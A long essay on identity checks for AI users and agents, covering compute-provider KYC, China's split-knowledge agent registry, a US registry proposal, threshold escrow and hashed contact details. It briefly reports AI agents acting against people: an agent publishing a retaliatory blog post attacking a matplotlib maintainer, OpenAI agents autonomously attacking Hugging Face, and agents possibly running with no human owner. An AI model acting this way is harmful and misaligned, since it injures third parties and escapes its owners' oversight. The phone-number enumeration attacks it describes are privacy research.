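Persona has attracted suspicion partly because of its investors, who include Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel co-founded. Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic. Discord chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026 and dropped it when users objected. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel is not on the board, doesn't advise the company and has no role in its operations, Biometric Update reports.

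Persona also had a security incident in which about 2,500 of its files were accessible at an internet address authorised for US government use. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* adds that the sensitivity of the files is unclear. Kim's answer about Thiel doesn't establish what Persona checks people against, or on whose behalf.

OpenAI says its review of a business may include "compliance or risk screening", but doesn't name the databases. Banks doing this kind of screening often search sanctions lists and negative press coverage. If a verification firm did the same, a reporter whom state media had called a terrorist might fail. She would struggle to find out why, because OpenAI gives no further details of individual decisions.

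### Checks on people who rent computers

A government can also require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the United States require this for customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Cloud providers would verify those customers, keep records and report high-risk ones to the government. The proposal was meant to close a gap in export controls, which can stop a foreign company from buying advanced chips but may not stop it from renting them. Renting is also easier to control than buying, since a provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time.

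The threshold for identity checks matters for privacy because training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, so a dissident with a small server would fall far below the threshold.

The rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 was much broader. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented, and to collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would have held these details even for a foreign customer renting a cheap server to host a banned newspaper. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have exempted a provider from the identification rules if it ran an approved programme against abuse, which suggests that the department saw other ways to reach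 its goal.

The department had not finalised the rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty. The identification duty was based on a different order, which Trump had signed in 2021, and the revocation did not affect it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a top model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, does not include this requirement.

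In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a possible way around their safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *US Orders Anthropic To Restrict Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed but suspended access. The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

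Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might be introducing identity checks to bring the models back. Shihipar said the checks were unrelated to bringing them back. Either way, a company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can obey an order like this only by cutting everyone off, which gives every AI company a reason to learn its customers' nationalities.

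### What each purpose requires

Companies and governments have several purposes for these checks, and most of them require less than a name.

To keep out a banned user, the company only has to recognise someone who comes back. Google uses selfie videos and IDs to check that a person hasn't broken its rules with a different account. A nullifier could do this without a face or a document, as long as the issuer gives each person only one credential. The company would keep a list of banned nullifiers and check each newcomer's against it.

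An ordinary nullifier would also let the company link all of a customer's visits. Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith avoided this in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007). In a simplified version, each visit uses a new base, and the visitor raises it to the power of her secret. With the toy numbers from earlier, the journalist's secret is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. If the base is 3 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, she sends 3⁷, which is 2 modulo 23, and then 4⁷, which is 8. In a large enough group, nobody without the secret could tell that the same person sent both.

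To ban whoever visited on Monday, the company publishes the pair (3, 2). Every later visitor must then prove in zero knowledge that 3 raised to their own secret does not leave a remainder of 2. A visitor whose secret is 5 can do so, because 3⁵ leaves 13. The journalist, who was Monday's visitor, can't, so she is kept out, although the company never learns her name or which other visits were hers. But visitors need a proof for every entry on the list, which becomes slow when a company has banned a million people.

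Screening a customer against a sanctions list requires a proof that she isn't on it. Suppose the list contains the document numbers 12, 40 and 77. Its publisher sorts them and signs each neighbouring pair, (12, 40) and (40, 77). A customer with document number 53 proves in zero knowledge that her number lies strictly between the two numbers in a signed pair, without revealing her number or the pair. The holder of number 40 can't do this, because no signed pair has 40 strictly between its two numbers.

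Real sanctions lists contain aliases, several spellings of one name and approximate birth dates, so a human often has to decide whether a near match is the same person. American sanctions also cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if no list names the company. An anonymous proof can therefore replace an exact comparison of document numbers, but not all of sanctions screening. Companies that face penalties for mistakes may also be unwilling to rely on such a proof until a regulator says they can.

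Rules about regions need another kind of proof. Anthropic's rules depend on where a customer is and who owns or employs them, and a passport shows none of this. A Russian passport is some evidence that its holder might be in Russia and using a VPN, which is software that disguises a user's location. But if a Russian citizen lives in New Zealand, her New Zealand visa is better evidence of where she is. She could prove anonymously that she lives in a supported country if a trustworthy issuer had signed a record of her residence. She couldn't prove that she isn't a Russian citizen, so a check that required this would exclude her, however private it was.

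**Restricting dangerous capabilities.** A company might let a model discuss dangerous pathogens only with biologists, or write working attack code only for professional security testers. A laboratory or professional body could issue a credential, and the customer could prove that she holds one without revealing which one. The anonymity set may be small because few people in any country do such work.

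Checking a customer's qualifications reveals little about their intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher who died before any trial. The company would still have to watch for suspicious patterns, which requires linking each customer's requests to one another, and a stable pseudonym is enough to do that.

An anonymous proof can't identify who committed a crime on its own. After an attack, police who have only a log of valid proofs know that one of perhaps millions of credential holders was responsible. If they seize a suspect's secret, they can check it against the log, but they need a suspect first. To identify someone from the log, they need a payment record, a network address or some form of identity escrow, and a hostile government can use any of these to identify dissidents and journalists.

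### Would identification stop an attack?

The best argument for collecting names is that some customers may want a model's help to spread a disease or disable a hospital's computers. Banning the attacker afterwards doesn't help the victims, one person can't compensate thousands, and police may need to find the attacker within hours. Names also help when a model refuses a dangerous request, such as one for help culturing a pathogen. A company that knows the customer's name can report them to the police, while an anonymous ban leaves them free to try another company.

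Identity checks that require a physical document and a live selfie probably stop more amateurs than professionals. A person prepared to commit mass murder would presumably also use somebody else's passport, and stolen scans are plentiful, as the IDScan breach showed. But a scan isn't enough to pass these checks. The attacker also needs a convincing forgery and either a faked video or a stand-in who is willing to be filmed. Professionals can arrange all this. Stopping amateurs still has some value, because they are the people whose abilities a model would increase the most.

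The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run without an identity check. Egan and Heim's scheme wouldn't fill this gap, because running a published model takes far less computing power than training one. The reply is that identity checks still allow time to prepare defenses while the most capable models are available only from companies that host them. That is a good answer for cyberattacks, since software makers can use the time to find and repair flaws, but it's weaker for biological threats, because a vaccine or a better ventilation system can take years to reach people.

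The other objection is that identity checks burden honest people who lack the right papers, while criminals can buy them. Companies can reply that only certain features require a check. OpenAI lets customers who fail this verification keep the access they already have, and Google does much the same for those who decline. An exile in that position would go without some advanced features but could still run her agent. But according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company sometimes requires an ID to confirm that a user is eligible for its services at all, and makes no exceptions. The Claude users with Russian passports say they lost their whole accounts.

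Companies could also accept other evidence, such as vouching. Google sometimes lets one account holder vouch for another, and may restrict both accounts if the newcomer breaks the rules. A press union could vouch for an exiled reporter on similar terms, which would give it a reason to be careful about whom it sponsored. Vouching would suit the reporter better than it would suit her confidential sources, because it leaves a record that two people know each other.

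If anything justifies asking for a customer's name, it is the danger of an attack when the customer wants help with pathogens or working attack code. Most customers want no such help, so that danger doesn't justify asking everyone at sign-up. If companies checked identity only for dangerous requests, the journalist, whose agent collects court filings, could keep using it without showing anyone her passport.

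## Agent registries that seal the owner's identity: China's system and a US proposal

A company rarely needs a customer's name until something has gone badly wrong, and then the police may need it within hours. With identity escrow, somebody checks the owner's identity in advance, the agent works under a pseudonym, and a third party can reveal the owner under stated conditions. The owner's safety depends on that third party following the conditions.

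The most detailed plan to do this for AI agents comes from China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that ties each agent to a verified owner and hides the owner from every business the agent deals with. Yifan He founded Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system, and has a commercial interest in the joint venture that runs it. The other authors work for the State Information Center (SIC), which owns most of the venture, for the national internet registry, and for the state service that keeps data on registered companies. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so the details come from people with a stake in it, though they admit to more weaknesses than they would in a sales document.

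### Two agencies with half the answer each

He and colleagues call their mechanism split-knowledge binding. Suppose a lawyer in Chengdu runs an agent on her own laptop to collect court judgments. She would register it like this:

1. She opens the SIC's app, which passes her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The ministry checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
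2. The ministry sends the SIC a confirmation that she is a real, verified person, along with a reference number. The number is a pairwise pseudonym that she has only at the SIC, which doesn't receive her name.
3. The SIC gives her a digital identifier, and she installs a piece of software from the SIC alongside her agent. The agent keeps a private key, and the SIC registers the matching public key.
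4. The SIC signs a credential that ties this public key to her identifier. The internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, the software makes a fresh proof from the credential. The service learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof on file.

The face scan happens only once. To add a second agent, the lawyer just registers another key. (A company goes through the same steps, except that the company-data service checks it instead of the police.)

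| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Her name and her reference number | Which agents are hers |
| State Information Center | Her reference number, and the keys and identifiers of all her agents | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's public address and key | Her name and reference number |
| A service the agent uses | The agent's identifier and a log of its calls | Her name and reference number |

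If the agent defrauds a shop, an investigating authority takes the agent's identifier from the shop's log and orders the SIC to hand over the reference number linked to it. The authority then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority combines the two agencies' records, and neither agency sees the other's, even during the trace.

This is much better than a passport scan at every shop, because a thief who copied the shop's database would find no names in it. The SIC holds the agents' records and the ministry holds the names, so stealing either database alone would not reveal who owns which agent. Such thefts do happen. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people. Since 2017 China's Cybersecurity Law has also required many online services to establish their users' real identities, so the SIC's reference number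 would often replace a name on file at each company rather than anonymity.

He and colleagues use the split to answer part of the standard case against escrow, which Harold Abelson and other security researchers made in 1997 and again in 2015. Those researchers warned that a system built to give the authorities access also gives thieves a single, very valuable target. Dividing the records between two agencies removes the single target. The researchers also warned that such a system, once it exists, makes official access normal and hard to reverse. He and colleagues concede that their architecture does not solve this problem.

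### Whether the system has launched

In July 2026 the system was in internal testing, and its builders planned to launch it publicly by the end of September. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. Chinese organisations also announced several other ways of identifying agents that year.

The government has encouraged all of this. In May three national bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). One was the planning commission that the SIC belongs to. The commentary site Geopolitechs says the guidelines discuss registration platforms and digital identities for agents. In June the national standards authority released seven documents on how agents should connect with one another. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes them as guidance targeting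 problems that include weak traceability and identity management. By late July more than 2,000 agents in important industries had received identity codes under these standards, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

CAICT, a state research academy, runs a separate identity network. It began a trial in Beijing and added a second centre in Xiamen on 18 September. According to the *Xiamen Daily* (2026), an academy official said at the Xiamen launch that the network is meant to establish who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. By October the academy was inviting outside developers to apply, the *Securities Times* (2026) reported.

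CNNIC, which issues the addresses in He and colleagues' system, has also launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168 (2026) reported in October that this platform identifies agents through domain names, certificates and a log of registrations that nobody can alter unnoticed. On 4 November, a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen unveiled an "agent identity registration and resolution platform". *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) did not say who operates it, so it is unclear whether this is the system that He and colleagues built. None of these autumn reports mentions dividing records between the SIC and the police ministry.

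That leaves open whether the sealed design will become the norm in China or remain one of several registries. Registration with the SIC is voluntary under current law, and He and colleagues say they don't know whether legislation will change that. Meanwhile, services can refuse unregistered agents, and the pressure to register will grow as more services refuse them.

### Limits that the builders concede

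The most important limit is that the separation between the agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. The law requires the SIC and the ministry to refuse improper requests, but no technical barrier stops them from granting one. Both belong to the same state, which can lawfully compel them. He and colleagues say that the system changes the effort and procedure required to identify somebody, but doesn't make it impossible.

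The person traced doesn't find out. The SIC knows only that it handed over a number, and the ministry knows only that it looked one up, so neither could tell her. The investigating authority could, but the design does not require it to. Without notice, she cannot contest a trace before it happens and may not be able to afterwards.

Oversight is difficult for a related reason. Each agency can log its own half of a trace, but an inspector who combined the two logs could identify people, which the split is meant to prevent. He and colleagues therefore withdraw any claim that somebody can audit a whole trace. They recommend an independent oversight body, limits that expire unless renewed, and published totals, none of which the system has yet. Totals alone would catch some abuse. If the ministry looked up 900 of the SIC's reference numbers in a month when the SIC had surrendered only 600, somebody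 would have obtained 300 numbers improperly. But the totals would still match even if an authority had obtained every order on a false pretext.

The agent's public identifier is the same everywhere, unlike the owner's reference number. If the lawyer's agent visits a court archive, a bookshop and a train-ticket site, the three can combine their logs into a history of that agent. The history contains no name, but it may still reveal the owner, especially if the agent buys tickets from Chengdu to the towns where her clients stand trial. He and colleagues accept that no identity system can prevent this kind of inference, although using a different pseudonym for each service would make the logs harder to link.

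The SIC can see even more, because one reference number covers all of a person's agents. It can tell which agents have the same owner without knowing who the owner is. It could use a separate number for each agent, but that would make it harder to cut off all of a criminal's agents at once.

When an authorised government agency asks, the SIC can put a person on a blocklist. Services will then reject that person's agents the next time they present their credentials, a mechanism that He and colleagues call a "pseudonymous kill switch". They have not settled which agencies may ask for it or how a blocked person could appeal.

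### When the police are the threat

If the Chengdu lawyer defends people accused of subversion, the split protects her much less than it protects other owners, because one of the two agencies is the Ministry of Public Security, which also oversees China's ordinary police. He and colleagues describe an authority outside both agencies that compels each in turn, but they also count law enforcement among the bodies that may trace an agent. A police officer would need a reference number from the SIC and could then get the name from a colleague at the ministry.

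The trace that He and colleagues describe starts with an agent and ends with a person, much as the Chinese police started with an email and had to find its sender, Shi Tao. The records could also be searched in the other direction. An officer who already suspected the lawyer could look up her reference number at the SIC and ask for every agent under it. The officer could then collect those agents' histories from the services they had used and see what the agents had been reading.

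Even if the ministry never traces her, it knows she has registered with the SIC, because it issues her a reference number specifically for use there. It can't see her agents, but registration alone could attract attention if few people in her line of work register.

Critics attacked the ministry's identity service before anyone connected it to agents. When the government published draft rules for it in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared it to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. Her post soon disappeared from the social network Weibo. After the final rules came out in 2025, Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that the service would let the state both watch people and block them across the internet.

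Officials answer that the service is voluntary and that it protects people's data from companies. Under the rules, which took effect in July 2025, a platform that checks a user through the service generally can't also demand her identity details. He and his colleagues defend it on the same ground. They add that the split between the agencies wasn't devised for the state's convenience, because the service already gave ordinary platforms a number instead of a name. The service gives names only to government agencies with specific authorisation.

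The official defence holds for companies, since a platform that never receives identity cards can't leak them the way Discord's contractor may have. But it doesn't address Lao's and Xiao's worries about the state. With a central service, the ministry doesn't have to ask each platform who its users are, and people who depend on the service have more to lose if the ministry withdraws it.

He and colleagues consider escrow acceptable only where agents' actions have legal consequences, companies pose a greater threat to owners than the state does, and courts credibly restrain whoever does the tracing. If the courts don't, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here". The researchers decline to say whether China meets these conditions, which they consider a legal question outside their expertise. They do give the harshest reading of their own system, which is "state legibility of the agent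 economy with privacy as its business-facing surface".

For a dissident, China's system clearly fails the paper's own test. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Courts that reject independence on principle can't be relied on to refuse the police a trace in a political case. By that test the system is unsafe for the lawyer, although it may suit a shopkeeper who mainly wants to keep her details from online platforms.

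### A licence plate for agents

A US proposal would instead have a private registry seal the owner's identity. It builds on work by Alan Chan and colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that would show people when they were dealing with an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) described how each running copy of a system could have an ID linked to information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treated binding an agent to a legal person as a separate tool from giving it an ID or certifying how it behaves.

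He and colleagues credit Chan's group with describing the privacy costs of making agents identifiable. They also argue that visibility isn't enough, since someone could see everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) take up that problem in an August article based on a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. They wrote it shortly after OpenAI's agents had autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues fear that a future attacker might be harder to trace, or that an agent might keep itself running with no human behind it.

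Under their plan, an agent registers with a third party and receives pairwise pseudonyms that tie it to a legally responsible person. A website can ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of an "agent profile", such as which AI model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. Riskier transactions would call for more information, so opening a bank account or ordering biological materials might require details that browsing doesn't. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data in escrow and disclose some or all of it through due process if the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start on this without a new law or government agency.

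The US proposal compares its pseudonyms to licence plates, which mean little to a passer-by but let someone trace the driver through a registry. The pseudonyms protect privacy better than a plate does, because two websites that see different pseudonyms can't match them, whereas anyone with enough cameras can follow a car by its plate. The Chinese design is closer to a licence plate because it gives each agent one public identifier.

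A licence plate registry can also endanger people if it releases their details too readily. In 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles, after a private investigator got him her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994.

Hadfield and colleagues are vague about when the registry would reveal an agent's owner. They first say that counterparties and others could trace an owner by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but later say that disclosure of escrowed data would follow due process, which could be a very different rule. They also list direct disclosure of the owner's identity among the standard parts of an agent profile. An agent might be able to withhold that part, but websites would decide whether to check it, and the archive that asked the exiled journalist for a passport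 could turn away her agent for withholding it.

The journalist would still be better off than under the Chinese system, since her old government wouldn't run the registry and would have to go through a court in another country. How much that helps depends on what the court requires. New Jersey's appeal court set a good standard in 2001, when the company Dendrite sought the names of people who had criticised it on a message board. To unmask an anonymous speaker there, a plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. If a registry followed the same rule, the journalist could at least send a lawyer to argue before anyone opened her file.

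### Splitting the key

China's two-agency split relies on officials to obey the rules. Threshold escrow uses cryptography to reduce that reliance. It encrypts the owner's identity and divides the key among several holders, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt it. Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979.

A 2-of-3 scheme needs only a straight line. If the key is 5 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line is 5 + 3x, with arithmetic modulo 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 8, 11 and 14, which reduce to 8, 0 and 3. Each of the three holders receives one of these reduced values as a share.

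Any two points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. The first two holders can find it by subtracting the change between their two values from the first value, which gives 8 − (0 − 8) = 16, or 5 modulo 11. The last two holders get the same key from 3·0 − 2·3 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11.

One share by itself reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but a line through that point can start anywhere. If the key were 9 and the slope 10, the value would be 19, which wraps around to 8. All eleven keys remain equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help.

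But if the holders pooled their shares, anyone who saw the resulting key could unlock every owner's identity from then on. The holders can avoid this by applying their shares to one record at a time, as in this example, which uses the toy group from Schnorr's proof. The base is 2, the arithmetic is modulo 23, and exponents work modulo 11. Anyone can lock a record with the public key, 2⁵, which equals 9 modulo 23.

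Suppose the journalist's identity number is 4. She picks a random exponent, 8, and computes 2⁸, which leaves 3 when divided by 23, and 9⁸, which leaves 13. She multiplies her number by 13 to get 52, which leaves 6, and gives the archive the pair (3, 6). She would also prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted number is the one in her credential, because otherwise she could encrypt a stranger's number instead. She uses a new exponent on her next visit, so the pair changes and the archive can't use it to recognise her.

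Opening the record requires recovering the 13. The first holder raises 3 to the power of their share, 8, which leaves 6. The second holder does the same with their share, 0, and gets 1. They combine the results as before, but with squaring in place of doubling and division in place of subtraction: 6² ÷ 1 is 36, which leaves 13. Dividing 6 by 13 then gives 4, because 4 × 13 leaves 6. The two holders have identified one owner without either learning the other's share or the key.

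He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own, since no official can carry out an improper trace alone, but they give practical reasons for not using one. The holders would have to look after their shares for years and replace lost ones, and an unavailable holder could block a legitimate trace. The ministry's identity service would also need rebuilding. They also argue that the holders would in practice be state appointees, so their independence would still depend on institutions rather than mathematics.

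### Shares in different countries

That last argument is right if one state controls all the holders, because a government that can give orders to two agencies can just as easily order two holders to use their shares. But the mathematics allows the holders to be in different countries.

Suppose the three holders are courts or trusted organisations in Norway, Chile and Japan. The journalist's old government can't order any of them to reveal who she is. To trace her, it would have to persuade two of them, break into their systems, or bribe their staff. This changes the answer for her, because the government that threatens her can no longer trace her on its own authority. She is less protected if that government holds a share itself, since it then needs only one more.

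If the government wanted her name because she had embarrassed a minister, it would say that her agent had committed fraud or helped terrorists, and attach documents. The holders would need to examine the evidence, and could adopt a rule found in many extradition treaties, that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. That rule would exclude most requests about journalism, but not a request backed by well-forged evidence. Holders that routinely approved requests as a courtesy to other governments would give her little protection.

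He and colleagues predict that if countries take this seriously, a country with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet the first country's standards. They expect that agents bound to owners under one system will then have trouble dealing with agents from the other, and that the agent economy will divide between countries with strong courts and countries without them.

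Foreign holders respond more slowly, which matters when a hospital is under attack. They could agree to act within hours when lives are at stake and take weeks over anything else, but that would give requesters a reason to call everything an emergency. Requiring three of five holders to agree would make abuse even harder, but it would also slow urgent traces.

China is unlikely to adopt such a scheme because it would give foreigners a veto over its police. A private registry of the kind that Hadfield and colleagues propose could adopt it if the registry's own government allowed it. The registry would also have to deal with copies of identity documents held elsewhere. If the press union that issued the journalist's credential also kept a scan of her passport, a thief could steal the scan without needing any of the shares.

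### What a victim can get

Suppose an agent advertises flats that don't exist and a student loses her savings on a deposit. The Chinese system gives her no way to look up the agent's owner. She has to persuade an authority to start a trace, and if the police think her loss is too small, she may get nothing. He and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but defend the design, because companies and stalkers could pose as victims if victims could unmask owners without going through an authority.

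This is a fair defence only if the official route works. A student shouldn't need the police to take up her case before she can sue. A civil court that applied something like New Jersey's rule could unseal the owner's identity if she had good evidence, and could delay notifying the owner if a fraudster might move the money in the meantime. She also needs a record that connects the agent to the fraud. In the Chinese system, services keep the agent's proofs, and the agent can sign its messages. But if an agent harms somebody without presenting a credential or signing anything, the victim must rely on ordinary evidence.

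The student might also accept compensation instead of a name. If an owner had proved to the registry that an insurer would pay for damage up to some limit, the student could recover her deposit without learning who had taken it. But a deliberate fraudster would go unpunished until someone unsealed the owner's identity.

### Straw owners

A trace can lead to the wrong person even when it works as designed. A criminal might pay someone short of money to scan their face and register agents, or threaten or trick them into it. The credential is genuine, so a court that opens the seal gets the name of this straw owner, who may have no money to repay victims and little idea of what the agents did. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, because other real-name systems have produced them. They admit that a single face check makes the problem worse, because once the straw owner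 has passed it, the criminal can add agents at almost no cost.

The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would face the same problem, as they don't explain how it would establish that the registered owner actually controls the agent. The practice isn't limited to criminals. A dissident who feared registration might ask a friend to register for her, and the police would then pursue the friend.

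Checking the owner's face again for each new agent would make it harder for the criminal to register many agents, but it would also burden honest owners and give the ministry more face scans. A registry could instead limit how many agents one person may register. The SIC could do this already, since all of a person's agents share one reference number, but that number also lets it build a profile of the person. Giving every agent a new number would give the lawyer more privacy, but the SIC could no longer tell that a straw owner's 5,000 agents belonged to one person.

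Nullifiers can enforce a limit without the profile. The registry could allow ten agents per person and require each registration to include a nullifier computed from the owner's secret and a slot number from 1 to 10. The owner would prove in zero knowledge that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that the slot number is in range, without revealing the number. An eleventh registration would have to repeat a nullifier, so the registry would reject it. The registry still couldn't tell which agents had the same owner. After a crime, it could block the agent responsible at once, but it couldn't find the owner's other agents without the owner's secret.

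## Hashed contact details as proof that someone answers for an agent

Many people with a complaint about an agent want its owner to hear about the problem and stop it, and they don't need a court to unseal the owner's name for that. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

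In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Days later the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it. *Autonomous AI agent publishes reputational attack after code rejection* (2026) reports that Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him anonymously, and that the owner eventually did, saying the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Shambaugh was willing to do without the owner's name, but he had no way to send the owner a message.

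Draft standards for agents handle contact details very differently. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which a bot's operator describes the bot to websites. The card has an optional field for contacts, typically email addresses. This suits a company with a support desk, but an exiled journalist can't safely list her usual address.

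*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) keeps operators' contact details out of the central registry's records. The April version, *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), had an optional field for the operator's email address. Under the October version, only the registrar, the company that enrols the agent, may hold these details. The registrar doesn't have to collect them unless another rule requires it.

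A site therefore gets either an address that anyone can read or no assurance that an address exists. Hashed contact details might let the journalist prove that she has a working contact without showing it. No established protocol seems to do this for agents. According to Enterprise AI World, Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name company Identity Digital, says that agents still have no lasting link to their owners. The design below is therefore an illustration, though its parts are well known.

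### Why a hashed phone number hides nothing

If the journalist puts a plain hash of her phone number on her agent's card, anyone who already has her number can hash it and see that the agent is hers. Someone who doesn't have the number can recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches. A ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, and a computer doing a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

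Messaging apps made this mistake on a large scale. When someone installs one, it checks which people in their address book already have accounts. Signal used to do this by sending its servers hashes of the phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured how little protection this gave. They counted about 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide. Two graphics cards could in theory hash all of them in under 13 seconds, although off-the-shelf cracking software, which handles phone numbers inefficiently, took 15.3 hours.

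Hagen and colleagues then spent about a day computing a 24-gigabyte table on a single desktop-class machine. With it they could recover a phone number from its hash more than 99.99% of the time, in 52 milliseconds on average. A dishonest employee, a thief or an intelligence agency with access to the hashes could do the same.

Agent registries can run into this problem too. When an owner enrols an agent with a physical security token, Drake's registry stores a hash of the manufacturer's code and the token's serial number. The serial number in Drake's example has eight digits, so a computer could try every number of that length in a tenth of a second. Because the hash can't prevent this, protection depends on Drake's rules that the registry must encrypt these hashes and must not publish them in ordinary look-ups.

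A slower hash function helps a bit. Hagen and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a graphics card computes 2.6 hashes a second with Argon2, compared with nearly 800 million with the older SHA-1. At 2.6 hashes a second, one card would take about 120 years to try ten billion phone numbers, and a thousand cards would take about six weeks. But if the journalist's old government suspects 200 exiled reporters and already has their phone numbers, one card can check them all in 77 seconds.

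Adding a long random salt, as in the commitments described earlier, prevents people who don't have the salt from finding her number by trying all ten billion possibilities. But it also prevents the archive from checking the published string, which might hide her number, a disconnected number or nonsense. She can't solve this by giving the archive the salt, since the archive could then try all ten billion numbers itself.

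### Matching numbers without revealing them

Messaging apps can't give every number its own secret salt, because they have to match one person's address book against everybody's accounts. A site might want to match numbers too. For example, the archive could have the phone numbers of people it has banned and want to know whether any of them now own agents enrolled with a certain registrar.

The archive and the registrar could compare lists through private set intersection, a procedure that reveals which entries two lists share but none of their other entries. One way to build it uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which works like a hash that requires a secret key. The key's holder helps others compute it without seeing their inputs.

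For example, suppose the registrar's key is 5 in the toy group from Schnorr's proof, and the archive wants to check a phone number that corresponds to 3.

1. The archive picks a random exponent, 4, and sends the registrar 3⁴, which leaves 12 modulo 23.
2. The registrar raises 12 to its key, 5, and sends back the result, 18.
3. The archive undoes its own exponent by raising 18 to the power 3, since 4 × 3 leaves 1 modulo 11. It gets 13.

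The registrar would have got the same answer, 3⁵, by applying its key to the number directly. The archive gets this answer without revealing the 3 to the registrar or seeing the key. The registrar also gives the archive the processed values of all its customers' numbers, and the archive looks for 13 among them.

Unlike with plain hashing, a thief who steals the processed list can't test guesses on their own computer, because every guess needs the registrar's help and the registrar can limit how often it helps. The main practical drawback is the size of the download. Hagen and colleagues report that when WhatsApp had two billion users, each would first have had to download about eight gigabytes. A registrar of agents would presumably have a much shorter list.

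However, private set intersection doesn't stop someone from checking every possible phone number. Hagen and colleagues used 100 accounts over 25 days to check all 505 million possible US mobile numbers on Signal, and found 2.5 million users. They point out that private set intersection can make such attacks harder to notice, because the server can't see that someone is submitting completely different numbers each time. In 2019 it emerged that people could use Telegram's contact matching to find the phone numbers behind nicknames in group chats, which may have endangered many protesters in Hong Kong.

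Limits on such queries later failed at WhatsApp. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, generated 63 billion plausible phone numbers and asked WhatsApp which ones had accounts, using a single server at the University of Vienna. WhatsApp didn't stop them from checking 7,000 numbers a second in each session, and they found 3.5 billion accounts.

Those accounts included 2.3 million with numbers from China and 1.6 million with numbers from Myanmar, both of which had banned WhatsApp. Another 59 million had Iranian numbers, equal to about two-thirds of the country's population, shortly before Iran lifted its own ban. The messages were encrypted, but in a country with a ban, having an account can be enough to get someone into trouble. A government that ran the same search could ask phone companies who owned the numbers.

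WhatsApp now limits how many different numbers an account can look up over its lifetime, and Gegenhuber and colleagues confirmed by early October 2025 that the fix worked. Limits like this greatly slow mass searches. Checking ten billion numbers takes about 17 days at 7,000 guesses a second, but about 270,000 years at 100 guesses a day. The government with 200 suspects would still finish in two days, though, and if it seized the registrar's key it could go back to guessing on its own computers.

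It is therefore better for people at risk if nobody can look up owners by phone number. The archive can send a complaint without such a lookup, as long as it has good reason to think that somebody has tested the journalist's contact.

### A registrar that tests the contact

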